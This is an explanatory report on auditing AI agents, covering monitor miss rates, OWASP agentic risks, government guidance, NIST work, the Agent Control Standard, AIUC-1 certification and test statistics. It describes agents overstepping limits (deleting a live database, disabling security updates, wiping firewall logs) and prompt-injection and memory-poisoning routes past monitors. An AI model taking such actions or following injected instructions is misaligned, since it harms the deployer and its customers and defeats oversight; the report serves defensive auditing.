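At least one outside test of auto mode was unfavourable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 253 actions across four kinds of system administration. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets some actions through without it. The classifier missed the other 64, which were 70.3% of the dangerous actions it checked. The study deliberately varied how vague and how risky the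 requests were, and another Claude model did the initial labelling, so the result doesn't replace Anthropic's 17% miss rate. But it suggests that a miss rate measured on one set of cases doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models without it. The test's results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative, because its automatic review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The published results don't include how much harmless work either product blocked during the test.

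The retailer can measure false alarms by running a detector over a week of its own traces and having someone check what it flags. In Liu's study, detectors that raised many false alarms on one simulated agent tended to do so on the other, but detection rates on one agent were a poor guide to rates on the other. To estimate detection, the retailer would have to plant attacks in its own tickets, product names and order notes, in a test environment where the refunds aren't real.

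## Which standards and official guidance exist?

The retailer could write its own criteria for an agent audit or take them from published documents, which fall into four kinds. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP (2025) released on December 9, 2025, is a list of risks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, is a set of recommended controls. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its AI work. The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP took over in 2026, is a technical specification for how pieces of software connect. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

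| Document | Kind | What an auditor can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | List of risks | Whether the company has dealt with each risk | How much testing is enough |
| Six-agency guidance | Recommended controls | Whether particular controls exist | How often to review them, and what result is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management-system standard | Whether the company manages AI as the standard requires | How any one agent behaves |
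| Agent Control Standard | Technical specification | Whether other software can inspect and stop an agent's actions | Which actions to stop |

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with its list of ten risks for agentic applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces the list with examples from real incidents.

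Several of the risks concern permissions. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, for example through prompt injection, as in EchoLeak. In tool misuse (ASI02), the agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use, as the support agent would if it issued fifty wrongful refunds of $200. In identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), an agent acts far beyond its intended scope, for instance with leaked credentials. An access audit mainly addresses ASI03, but it also limits the damage from the other two.

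Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) is particularly hard to monitor. Suppose a malicious ticket on Monday leads the support agent to save a note that a customer is pre-approved for refunds, and the agent acts on that note on Friday. A monitor that examines each run separately may miss the cause, because the ticket isn't in Friday's trace. An auditor should therefore check that the retailer records every change to the agent's memory. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) occurs when the agent's confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action, so it matters wherever the retailer relies on a clerk's approval.

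The list also covers compromised components that an agent loads while running (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), forged messages between agents (ASI07), failures that spread through connected systems (ASI08) and rogue agents (ASI10), which act against their operator's wishes without an attacker.

The categories overlap, and the choice between them can affect the fix. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the deletion of Lemkin's database as a case of rogue agents, a category they associate with misalignment and concealment. The deletion fits tool misuse at least as well, because the agent had working access to the live database. An auditor who calls it a rogue agent may recommend closer monitoring, while one who calls it tool misuse is more likely to recommend removing the access, which works whatever the agent's reasons were and is roughly what Replit did.

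Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of the ten. According to OWASP (2026), the 2026 edition of its separate list for language-model applications draws on thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than it needs, ranks third on that list. Incident data is biased, however, because it includes only what somebody noticed and reported.

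An auditor can use the agentic list as a set of headings, asking under each one what the retailer has done and what evidence it has. Turning the headings into tests requires further choices. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, for example, assigns 41 controls to the ten risks. Another company could choose different controls, so two products advertised as covering the OWASP list may test for different things.

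### Recommendations from six cyber agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the joint guidance on May 1, 2026. The guidance sorts agent risks into five categories, illustrated mostly with hypothetical examples.

Privilege risks come from excessive access. In one case, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took those actions. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only when the agent starts, so that an old "allow" decision stays in force after circumstances change. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way. For example, an agent told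 to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks are failures that spread between connected agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can work out which one caused it.

Much of the agencies' advice on access is specific enough to check. They want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register. The company should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running and refuse access to unregistered ones. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and a central policy service should check each request as it arrives. An auditor can test the register by starting an unregistered agent in a test environment and seeing whether the customer database accepts its calls.

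The agencies also recommend monitoring an agent's memory, tool calls and internal reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. Agents should have no write access to logs, and any request to delete logs should require human approval. In the guidance's example, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, not the agent.

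Some of the recommendations are weaker than they look. The agencies suggest having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, but this adds little if the agents share a model. They also recommend that agents supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. This stops an impostor, but an agent following an injected instruction can also supply valid proof. The agencies call for comprehensive logs but acknowledge that these can become so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find.

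The strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The support agent reads customer records and pays out money, so an auditor who took the recommendation literally would have to report the whole deployment as a departure from the guidance. But the agencies don't define where low risk ends, so the retailer could argue that a $200 limit and a narrow lookup are enough, and the auditor would have to decide whether they are.

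The guidance recommends "regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures", which is the closest it comes to recommending an independent audit. It doesn't specify how often these reviews should happen, who is qualified to do them or what they should test.

The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of security controls, has also written guidance with two security vendors. Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* describes the three guides, which cover language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. A retailer that already uses the catalogue can extend it to agents without adopting a new framework. Both vendors sell products for controlling what AI systems can reach, so they have an interest in what the guides recommend.

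### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Neither issues certificates, so a company that wants one hires a separate certification body, which reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them.

The auditor looks for an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of how AI systems could affect people, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems. An annex lists 38 controls, which include monitoring AI systems in operation and keeping event logs at least while a system is in use. The company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

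The independent audit in this process examines the organisation rather than the agent. Suppose the retailer has assessed the risk of its support agent's access to 2 million customer records, assigned an owner to that risk and recorded a manager's decision to accept it. The certification auditor may question the decision but could still find that the management system meets the standard. The audit doesn't require anyone to send the agent a malicious ticket or attempt a $201 refund. If the retailer later replaces the model, the certificate remains valid as long as the retailer follows its own procedure for changes.

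The certificate also has a scope, which the company proposes. A retailer could certify the team that builds its product recommendations and leave out customer service. A business partner that relies on the certificate should therefore read the scope and the list of omitted controls.

The standard is still useful to an agent auditor. A company that keeps an inventory of its AI systems and names an owner for each has already done some of the work of an access audit. It is also more likely to fix what the auditor finds, because the standard requires it to track and correct failures.

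### What NIST has issued

NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims for the initiative: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols for agents, and advancing research on agent security and identity.

NIST began with a request for information that covered threats particular to agents, human supervision, secure development, and monitoring, logging and incident response, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Separately, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity and access standards to agents. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's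 *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

In September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In NIST's newer documents, "SI agent" therefore means any AI agent, regardless of capability.

The identity project has so far produced two blog posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, argues that agents need the same identity foundation as people and other software. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should leave a tamper-evident record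 that it can't alter. Software outside the model should decide what the agent may do, because "guardrails alone are insufficient".

An auditor could turn several of these principles into tests, for example by trying to alter the log with the agent's own credential. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, so even a careful company may fall short of some. The project will end with a practice guide that describes working examples built with commercial products. The guide should help auditors more than the principles do, because they can then compare a company's set-up with one that NIST has tried.

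NIST has also done related work that is not limited to agent identity. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes an early draft that adds AI considerations, including some for agents, to NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The public comment period closed on January 30, 2026. The draft isn't binding, but the article suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark of reasonable care.

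#### Practices for incidents

On October 16, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when companies train or evaluate agents. Two of these agencies had already helped write the six-agency guidance, which appeared five months earlier. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is therefore wrong to call the October practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents.

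The practices are mainly for organisations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers can use them too. They recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They also list independent external auditors as one way to prepare. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm they have contained an incident before the agents resume work, and notify the government.

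The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker supplied the instruction. By this definition, the intrusion into the Medicare portal was a control incident, but EchoLeak was an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction is sensible, since control incidents call for better control of the agent and cybersecurity incidents call for better defence against attackers. But a company that discovers its agent emailed customer data to a stranger may not know which kind of incident it has until it examines the text the agent read. A deployer that reported only control incidents would omit successful prompt injections.

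Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. The Medicare case supports this concern, because Services Australia learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI.

NIST has published findings from a May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour, and that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several services. Participants recommended revoking credentials as part of containment and including incident notification in supplier contracts. NIST plans further recommendations on agents and monitoring.

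### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where other software can inspect or change what an agent is doing, and how a company can enforce its policies through them. A policy written once, such as a refund limit, should then work on any platform that follows the standard. Without a shared standard, a company whose agents run on several platforms may have to write the same limit separately for each one.

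*Agent Control Standard*, an early description of the project, divides it into three parts. One defines the messages between the agent and a supervising program called the guardian agent. Another covers recording events in formats that existing monitoring and security tools use. The third requires a bill of materials, an up-to-date list of the agent's components, including its models and tools.

Suppose the support agent proposes a $250 refund. The platform pauses at a hook and sends the details to the guardian, which refuses because the refund exceeds the $200 limit. The platform then drops the call. An auditor can test whether the refund tool received the request, whether the trace records the refusal, and whether the bill of materials matches the tools the agent has.

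The standard doesn't specify what the limit should be, so a platform could fully comply while enforcing a limit of $20,000. Hooks, like any gateway, also miss refunds made by another route.

ACS is also at an early stage. According to the project description, the first version is a public preview containing documentation, definitions and data formats. The next version will add sample software. Only the last planned version will include an agent that supports refusing and modifying actions, along with extensions to MCP and to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. A buyer whose vendor claims to support ACS should ask to see the product block a call.

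Security vendors have shaped much of this work. The launch announcement on Business Wire lists two people from Zenity, which sells security for agents, among the coordinators. One of them, Michael Bargury, also sat on the expert review board for OWASP's list of agent risks. Pillar Security, another vendor, was a founding contributor to ACS. These companies benefit if every platform has common hooks for their products. Customers benefit too, because common hooks would make it easier to change vendors, and the open-source licence lets anyone implement the standard.

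Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials. It defines eight points at which software can check an agent and four possible decisions: allow, warn, deny or escalate. It also covers what happens when the check itself fails, which an auditor should test under either specification. If the platform lets refunds through when the supervising program crashes, an attacker can get a refund through by crashing that program.

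### How much testing is enough?

Suppose three auditors test the support agent for goal hijack, the first risk on OWASP's list. One sends it 10 malicious tickets, another 100 and the third 1,000, and none of the tickets succeeds. All three auditors could write "ASI01: tested, no findings", but their results justify very different levels of confidence.

If n independent attempts all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

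| Failed attempts | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance, at that limit, that at least one of five new attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even the last row applies only to attacks like those the auditor tried. Testing an agent with one crude instruction a thousand times reveals little about how it would withstand an attacker who studies it and adapts. To make results comparable, a standard would have to specify the kinds of attack, the number of attempts, the highest acceptable success rate and the changes that require a new test. OWASP's list of risks specifies none of these, and AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying agents, is one attempt to go further. The six agencies consider the evaluation methods themselves immature and warn in their guidance that existing gaps make "reliable validation of agent security and system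 architectures nearly impossible".

Until a standard sets the numbers, the retailer can derive them from the harm it is willing to accept. If it expects 10 malicious tickets a day and can tolerate one wrongful refund a month, the attack success rate has to stay below 1 in 300. Showing that with 95% confidence requires about 900 attempted attacks, all failing, which is feasible in a test environment.

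By the same method, if the retailer would accept one leak of the whole customer list in ten years, the auditor would need about 109,000 failed attempts to cause such a leak, and would have to start again whenever the model changed. Restricting the lookup to the customer on the ticket takes much less work, and an auditor can check that restriction directly.

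## What does an agent certificate test, and what is it worth?

If the retailer bought its support agent from a vendor, the vendor might offer a certificate, which is a statement by a certifying body that a named agent met a named standard at a given time. AIUC-1 is a private standard written for such certificates. To get one, a company has to submit evidence of its controls and let outsiders attack its agent, and the attacks continue every quarter.

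The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company had raised $15 million by July of that year. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founders had worked in insurance and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company plans to combine the standard with audits against it and liability insurance for agents. An agent that passes the audit could get better insurance terms, which would give vendors a financial reason to make their agents safer. Kvist compares this to car insurance, where airbags earn a driver a better rate.

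### What the standard covers

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements as of July 15. The 51 requirements cover six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent, for instance with prompt injections |
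| Safety | 12 | Stop the agent from giving advice outside its purpose |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of model |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons |

Under most requirements, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. For tool calls, the company should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and track every call. Human approval of sensitive calls, tamper-evident logs and full records of each call's parameters are optional, although an investigator would need those parameters to reconstruct a wrongful refund.

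Several whole requirements are also optional, including ongoing monitoring of the agent's outputs across the company's risk categories and a way for users to intervene in real time. Other requirements do cover monitoring for attacks and unauthorised actions. Still, two certified agents can differ a lot in how closely anyone watches them, so the retailer should ask for the audit report rather than rely on the certificate alone.

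The evidence is weakest in the "society" area, where a vendor can largely meet the two requirements with test results from the developer of the underlying model instead of its own. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society areas, because documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements there.

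### From scoping to certificate

The process starts with scoping, in which the company and its assessors define the system they will examine. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. But Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so each company can choose which product to submit. The company can also choose which tools and data flows to include. If it certified the support agent as a product that answers questions, the certificate wouldn't cover the refund tool.

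Next, AIUC's staff help the company gather policies, technical documents and test procedures, identify gaps and fix them. An accredited outside auditor assesses the controls, while AIUC tests the agent. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, the auditor then combines all the evidence, compares it with the requirements and writes a report. AIUC receives the report and issues the certificate.

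AIUC's submission includes an example close to the retailer's case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company supplies the transaction limits, the records of tool calls and the configuration that restricts the agent's tools. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report records the pass criteria, the findings, the fixes, the retest and the remaining risk. The organisation that uses the agent still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

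Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page about the customer-service agent's certificate, gives a typical timeline of 4 to 10 weeks. It says the certificate is valid for 12 months if technical tests take place at least every three months. AIUC's submission also describes recurring tests and an annual reassessment. The quarterly tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, customer-specific risks, invented answers and tool calls. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser suggests also asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

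### Who audits, and who has passed

Schellman, a large American firm that audits IT controls, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI, the British standards body, offers the audit of operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC accredits all its auditors itself. For ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, outside bodies accredit the auditors, and BSI describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, that sets rules for the firms that issue those certificates.

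Known certificate holders are mostly companies that sell AI products. Recraft (2025) announced its certificate in December 2025. It sells an image generator, which few people would call an agent, so its certificate illustrates Zeltser's point about definitions. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs followed in February 2026, and Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, in May. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki, lists two more holders, Fin and the automation company UiPath. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* adds the coding tool Cursor.

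Some of these companies have more than one role. ElevenLabs contributed to the standard, according to the wiki, and Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits of other companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, now includes AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry. Such overlaps are common in a small field with few experts, but they leave fewer outsiders to criticise the standard.

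### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs' certificate allowed it to insure its voice agents in February 2026. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs co-founder Mati Staniszewski says certification gives the company's partners a security framework and "AI insurance coverage". Kvist says certification addresses invented answers, unauthorised actions, data leaks and security flaws.

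Kvist's list describes the risks that the certificate addresses, which may not match what the policy pays for. The executives don't state the terms that would settle this, such as the maximum payout and the exclusions. Staniszewski's wording also doesn't make clear whether ElevenLabs' customers could claim directly or only benefit from the company's own cover. Goldman gives examples of what this type of policy could cover, including a sales agent that exposes personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. A retailer that wants to rely on a vendor's insurance should read the policy, because a $1 million limit, for example, might leave little for each customer if hundreds share it.

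The policy is evidence that at least one insurer thought the risk worth taking at some price. That price could reflect a safe agent, a low coverage limit, broad exclusions or the insurer's wish to enter a new market early.

### What 5,000 passed tests would show

Suppose a tester runs the support agent on 5,000 independent cases and it fails none. By the calculation in the previous section (about 3/n for n trials without a failure), the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.06%. If the cases were ordinary tickets, the retailer could still expect up to about 1.2 failures a day among its 2,000 daily tickets. If the 2,000 or so risk scenarios in UiPath's certification were all independent and UiPath's product passed every one, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.15%.

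The limit applies to the whole mixture of cases, and the retailer may care about only some of them. If the tester divided the 5,000 cases equally among AIUC's six subjects, only about 833 would involve tool calls. If none of those failed, the limit on the failure rate for tool calls would be 0.36%, six times the limit for the whole mixture.

The cases also have to be independent. Testers often write a few attacks and have software reword them. If the 5,000 cases are 100 attacks with 50 wordings each, and an agent that resists one wording nearly always resists the other 49, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent cases would, and the limit rises to about 3%.

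Repairs can make the result look better than it is. Sensiba describes testers finding vulnerabilities and the company fixing them before certification, which is a sensible way to improve an agent. But suppose the agent fails 40 of the 5,000 cases, the vendor blocks those 40 attacks, and the agent then passes all 5,000. If the repair only works on the exact attacks in the test, the agent still fails about 0.8% of new attacks. To support the 0.06% limit, the agent must pass 5,000 new cases after the repair.

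A person or program also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. If an automated judge misses 20% of failures at random, the limit on the failure rate rises slightly, to 0.075%. If it misses a whole type of failure, such as a refund of an allowed amount that goes to the wrong customer, the test sets no limit on how often that type occurs.

AIUC's published requirements set the frequency of tests but no minimum number of cases or maximum failure rate. AIUC tells companies to define the scope and methods of testing according to their own risks. This flexibility is reasonable, because a wrong refund and a wrong medical instruction shouldn't have the same pass mark, but it also means two agents can hold the same certificate after very different tests. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Cards* that even rigorous evaluations offer little insight when evaluators report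 them selectively or obscurely. The useful details for the retailer are how many cases each category had, how the tester chose them, how many the agent failed at first, and which version of the agent was tested.

### When the attacker or the agent changes

The 0.06% limit holds only if future cases resemble the test cases, and an attacker has every reason to make them different. Suppose 1 wording in 10,000 gets the support agent to issue a wrongful refund. A test of 5,000 random wordings has a 61% chance of missing every one that works. An attacker who can try 10,000 wordings automatically has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it on every ticket. The average success rate over all wordings is still 0.01%, but the rate among the attacks the retailer receives can be much higher.

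Adding a tool invalidates the inference for a simpler reason. If the vendor lets the agent issue store credit, the earlier 5,000 cases include no attempts to misuse that tool, so they put no upper limit on how often the agent would misuse it, however well it handled refunds.

A model update can change the agent's response to any of the cases, including those it passed. AIUC-1 requires a company to name who approves changes such as a new model or different guardrails, and to test the system internally before they go live. But an outside test might not follow for three months, and by then the support agent would have handled about 180,000 tickets with the new model.

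AIUC recommends more than this to banks. It says that new threats and changes to models, instructions, tools, credentials, memory or monitoring should trigger a reassessment of whatever they affect. Targeted retests would be a good condition for the retailer's contract. The vendor could rerun the tool-call tests after adding store credit without repeating the whole audit.

After a model update, retests can focus on findings that depend on the model, such as how well the agent resists malicious tickets. A $200 limit in the refund tool's own code still holds because the update doesn't change that code.

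### The vendor's agent and the retailer's agent

Even a current certificate covers only the agent as the vendor submitted it. Like a developer's model tests, it can't show what instructions, data and credentials the retailer later gives the agent.

Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, published by ElevenLabs, compares AIUC-1 with established standards for payment systems and cloud services. Limebear writes that those standards allowed businesses to deploy such systems "without extensive one-off vetting". A certificate may save every customer from asking the vendor the same basic questions, but it can't replace a check of the customer's own installation. AIUC agrees, telling regulators in its submission that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. This statement is more credible because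 it limits what AIUC claims for its own product.

One of the standard's optional controls would help with this by having the vendor document which security duties belong to the platform and which to the company that deploys the agent. The retailer should ask whether the vendor has done this, because if each side assigns a duty to the other, nobody performs it.

### One company with several interests

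AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser relays Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC is independent in the sense that it neither built nor runs the agents, but it earns more when more of them pass. When its staff have helped a vendor fix gaps, it is also partly testing the results of its own advice.

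Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, because an agency that gave a low rating risked losing the customer to a more generous rival. AIUC-1 certificates have only one issuer, so a vendor can't switch to another, but it can choose among auditors, who compete for repeat business. The pressure that distorted credit ratings therefore affects the auditors most directly, while AIUC's main temptation is to make its certificate common quickly.

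AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. This would be a strong answer if AIUC did bear those losses, and one that the rating agencies could not have given, but how much of them it bears is uncertain. According to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor Mindgard, AIUC earns a commission on a partner insurer's policies, plus a further commission that depends on results. Under this arrangement, AIUC would lose future income when claims are high, but the insurer would pay the claims. Kvist's remark that "leading insurers" have confidence in the approach also suggests that other companies provide at least some of the cover.

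AIUC's financial incentive to be strict depends on how much of the claims it bears. In an invented example, certifying a weak agent brings AIUC $50,000 in fees and commission and adds $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $150,000 by certifying the agent. If it paid only 10% of them, its share would be $20,000 and it would gain $30,000. Here, AIUC is better off refusing the certificate only if it bears more than a quarter of the extra claims.

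The partner insurers have money at stake, and they can demand stricter tests or withdraw. This is a check on AIUC, but a slow one, because claims may arrive a year or two after the certificate. It is also incomplete, because a certified vendor that buys no insurance creates no insured losses, and a data leak that nobody notices leads to no claim. The insurers' interests also don't fully match the retailer's. An insurer can profit from covering a risky agent by raising the premium or excluding the most likely losses, but the retailer would still have to deal with its customers.

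AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". Disclosure helps but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Figures on how many applicants fail, and on whether certified agents produce fewer claims than similar uncertified ones, would be much better evidence of strictness. AIUC could also give up control of the standard or of auditor accreditation. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2024) argues that separate boards should oversee audit standards and that a growing number of inconsistent standards is actively harmful. A board with no income from certificates or insurance could set AIUC-1's minimum tests and decide who may audit.

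None of this shows that AIUC has passed a weak agent. For now, a certificate is reasonable evidence that outsiders examined and attacked a particular product, and the report behind it can be more informative than a vendor's own assurances. The certificate is weaker evidence that the product is safer than an uncertified rival, because the rival may have equally good controls but not have applied for certification.

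### What a SOC 2 report adds

Many software vendors already have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year.

For the retailer, a Type 2 report could show whether the vendor promptly removed former employees' access to its systems, approved software changes and backed up data. These controls matter, since a former employee with a working login could read customers' tickets without any prompt injection. But as Zeltser notes, SOC 2 doesn't cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 addresses. A vendor with a spotless report can still have an agent that follows instructions hidden in a ticket. Some vendors therefore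 hold both a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, and Fieldguide also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

SOC 2 also has an incentive problem, because the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of these reports. But the AICPA, which sets the criteria, doesn't issue the reports or sell insurance based on them, so it is at least not in the business of passing vendors.

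## Who sells agent auditing and monitoring?

The retailer could buy separate products to find its agents, watch them, limit their access and store their records, and then pay an auditor to check the result. The Agent Security Index, an online directory of such products, listed 102 tools on November 20, 2026. Of these, 42 were open source, and 28 had been acquired or belonged to a parent company. The other 74 include products that Microsoft, Amazon and Google built themselves, so counting only those 28 understates large companies' share of the market.

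The count is only a rough guide to the market's size. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) listed 83 tools four weeks earlier, and the number in one category, run-time security and configuration checks, rose from 12 to 23 in that time. The compilers were probably adding products that already existed. The index's home page calls it independent and vendor-neutral but doesn't name the people or company behind it. The compilers check each listing against the vendor's website, which can confirm what the vendor claims but not whether the product works.

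### What the customer installs and receives

The index covers only tools, so it has no category for audit firms. Its "agent audit" category contains software that records what agents did. The table divides the market by the job each product does.

| Product | Firms | What the customer sets up | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding agents and checking their configuration | Zenity, Palo Alto Networks | Connections to its cloud accounts, business software and agent platforms | An inventory of agents, with risky settings flagged |
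| Run-time monitoring and blocking | Straiker, Arcjet | A connection to the agent platform, or a check in the path of each action | Alerts and, with a check in the path, blocked actions |
| Identity and access | Okta | An account for each agent in the company's login system | Access limits, a log of access decisions and a way to cancel tokens |
| Tool gateway | Aurascape, Docker | A gateway, and settings that route tool calls through it | Control over which tools an agent can call |
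| Adversarial testing | Promptfoo, Dreadnode | Test access to the agent | A list of the attacks that worked |
| Record-keeping | Fiddler AI, Vorlon | Connections that copy each agent's activity | A searchable record of runs |
| Compliance software | Drata, Vanta | Connections to company systems | Evidence arranged for auditors and customers |
| Independent audit | Schellman, BSI | No software; documents, logs and test access for the auditor | A report, sometimes with a certificate |

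Agent discovery products partly automate the first steps of an access audit. Help Net Security reports that Straiker's product lists agents and their connected tools, and flags settings such as unrestricted execution. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, launched an AI agent for similar work in November. A product that searches a whole company presumably needs broad read access, so an auditor should include it in the inventory too.

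Identity products control what an agent can log in to. Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* (2026) describes a log that records which agent requested access, for which user, and whether the system granted it. A browser plugin records when employees authorise new AI tools, and a manager can require human approval for risky actions. For the support agent, the log would record that the agent opened the order database while working for a given clerk, but not that the ticket contained an injected instruction, because the login system never reads the ticket.

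A tool gateway works only if calls go through it. Aurascape calls its product a "Zero-Bypass" gateway, but the company claims that it reduces the risk of bypass, according to *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026). A gateway can also have security flaws of its own. The Agent Security Index notes one in Docker's gateway that affected versions 0.21.0 through 0.42.1, so the retailer has to keep the gateway updated.

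Testing and record-keeping products don't intervene in what a live agent does. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack strategies against an agent before release and ranks what it finds, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Fiddler traces an agent's tool calls and reasoning, flags changes in its behaviour and keeps logs for compliance audits. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, the security company buying both firms, calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent".

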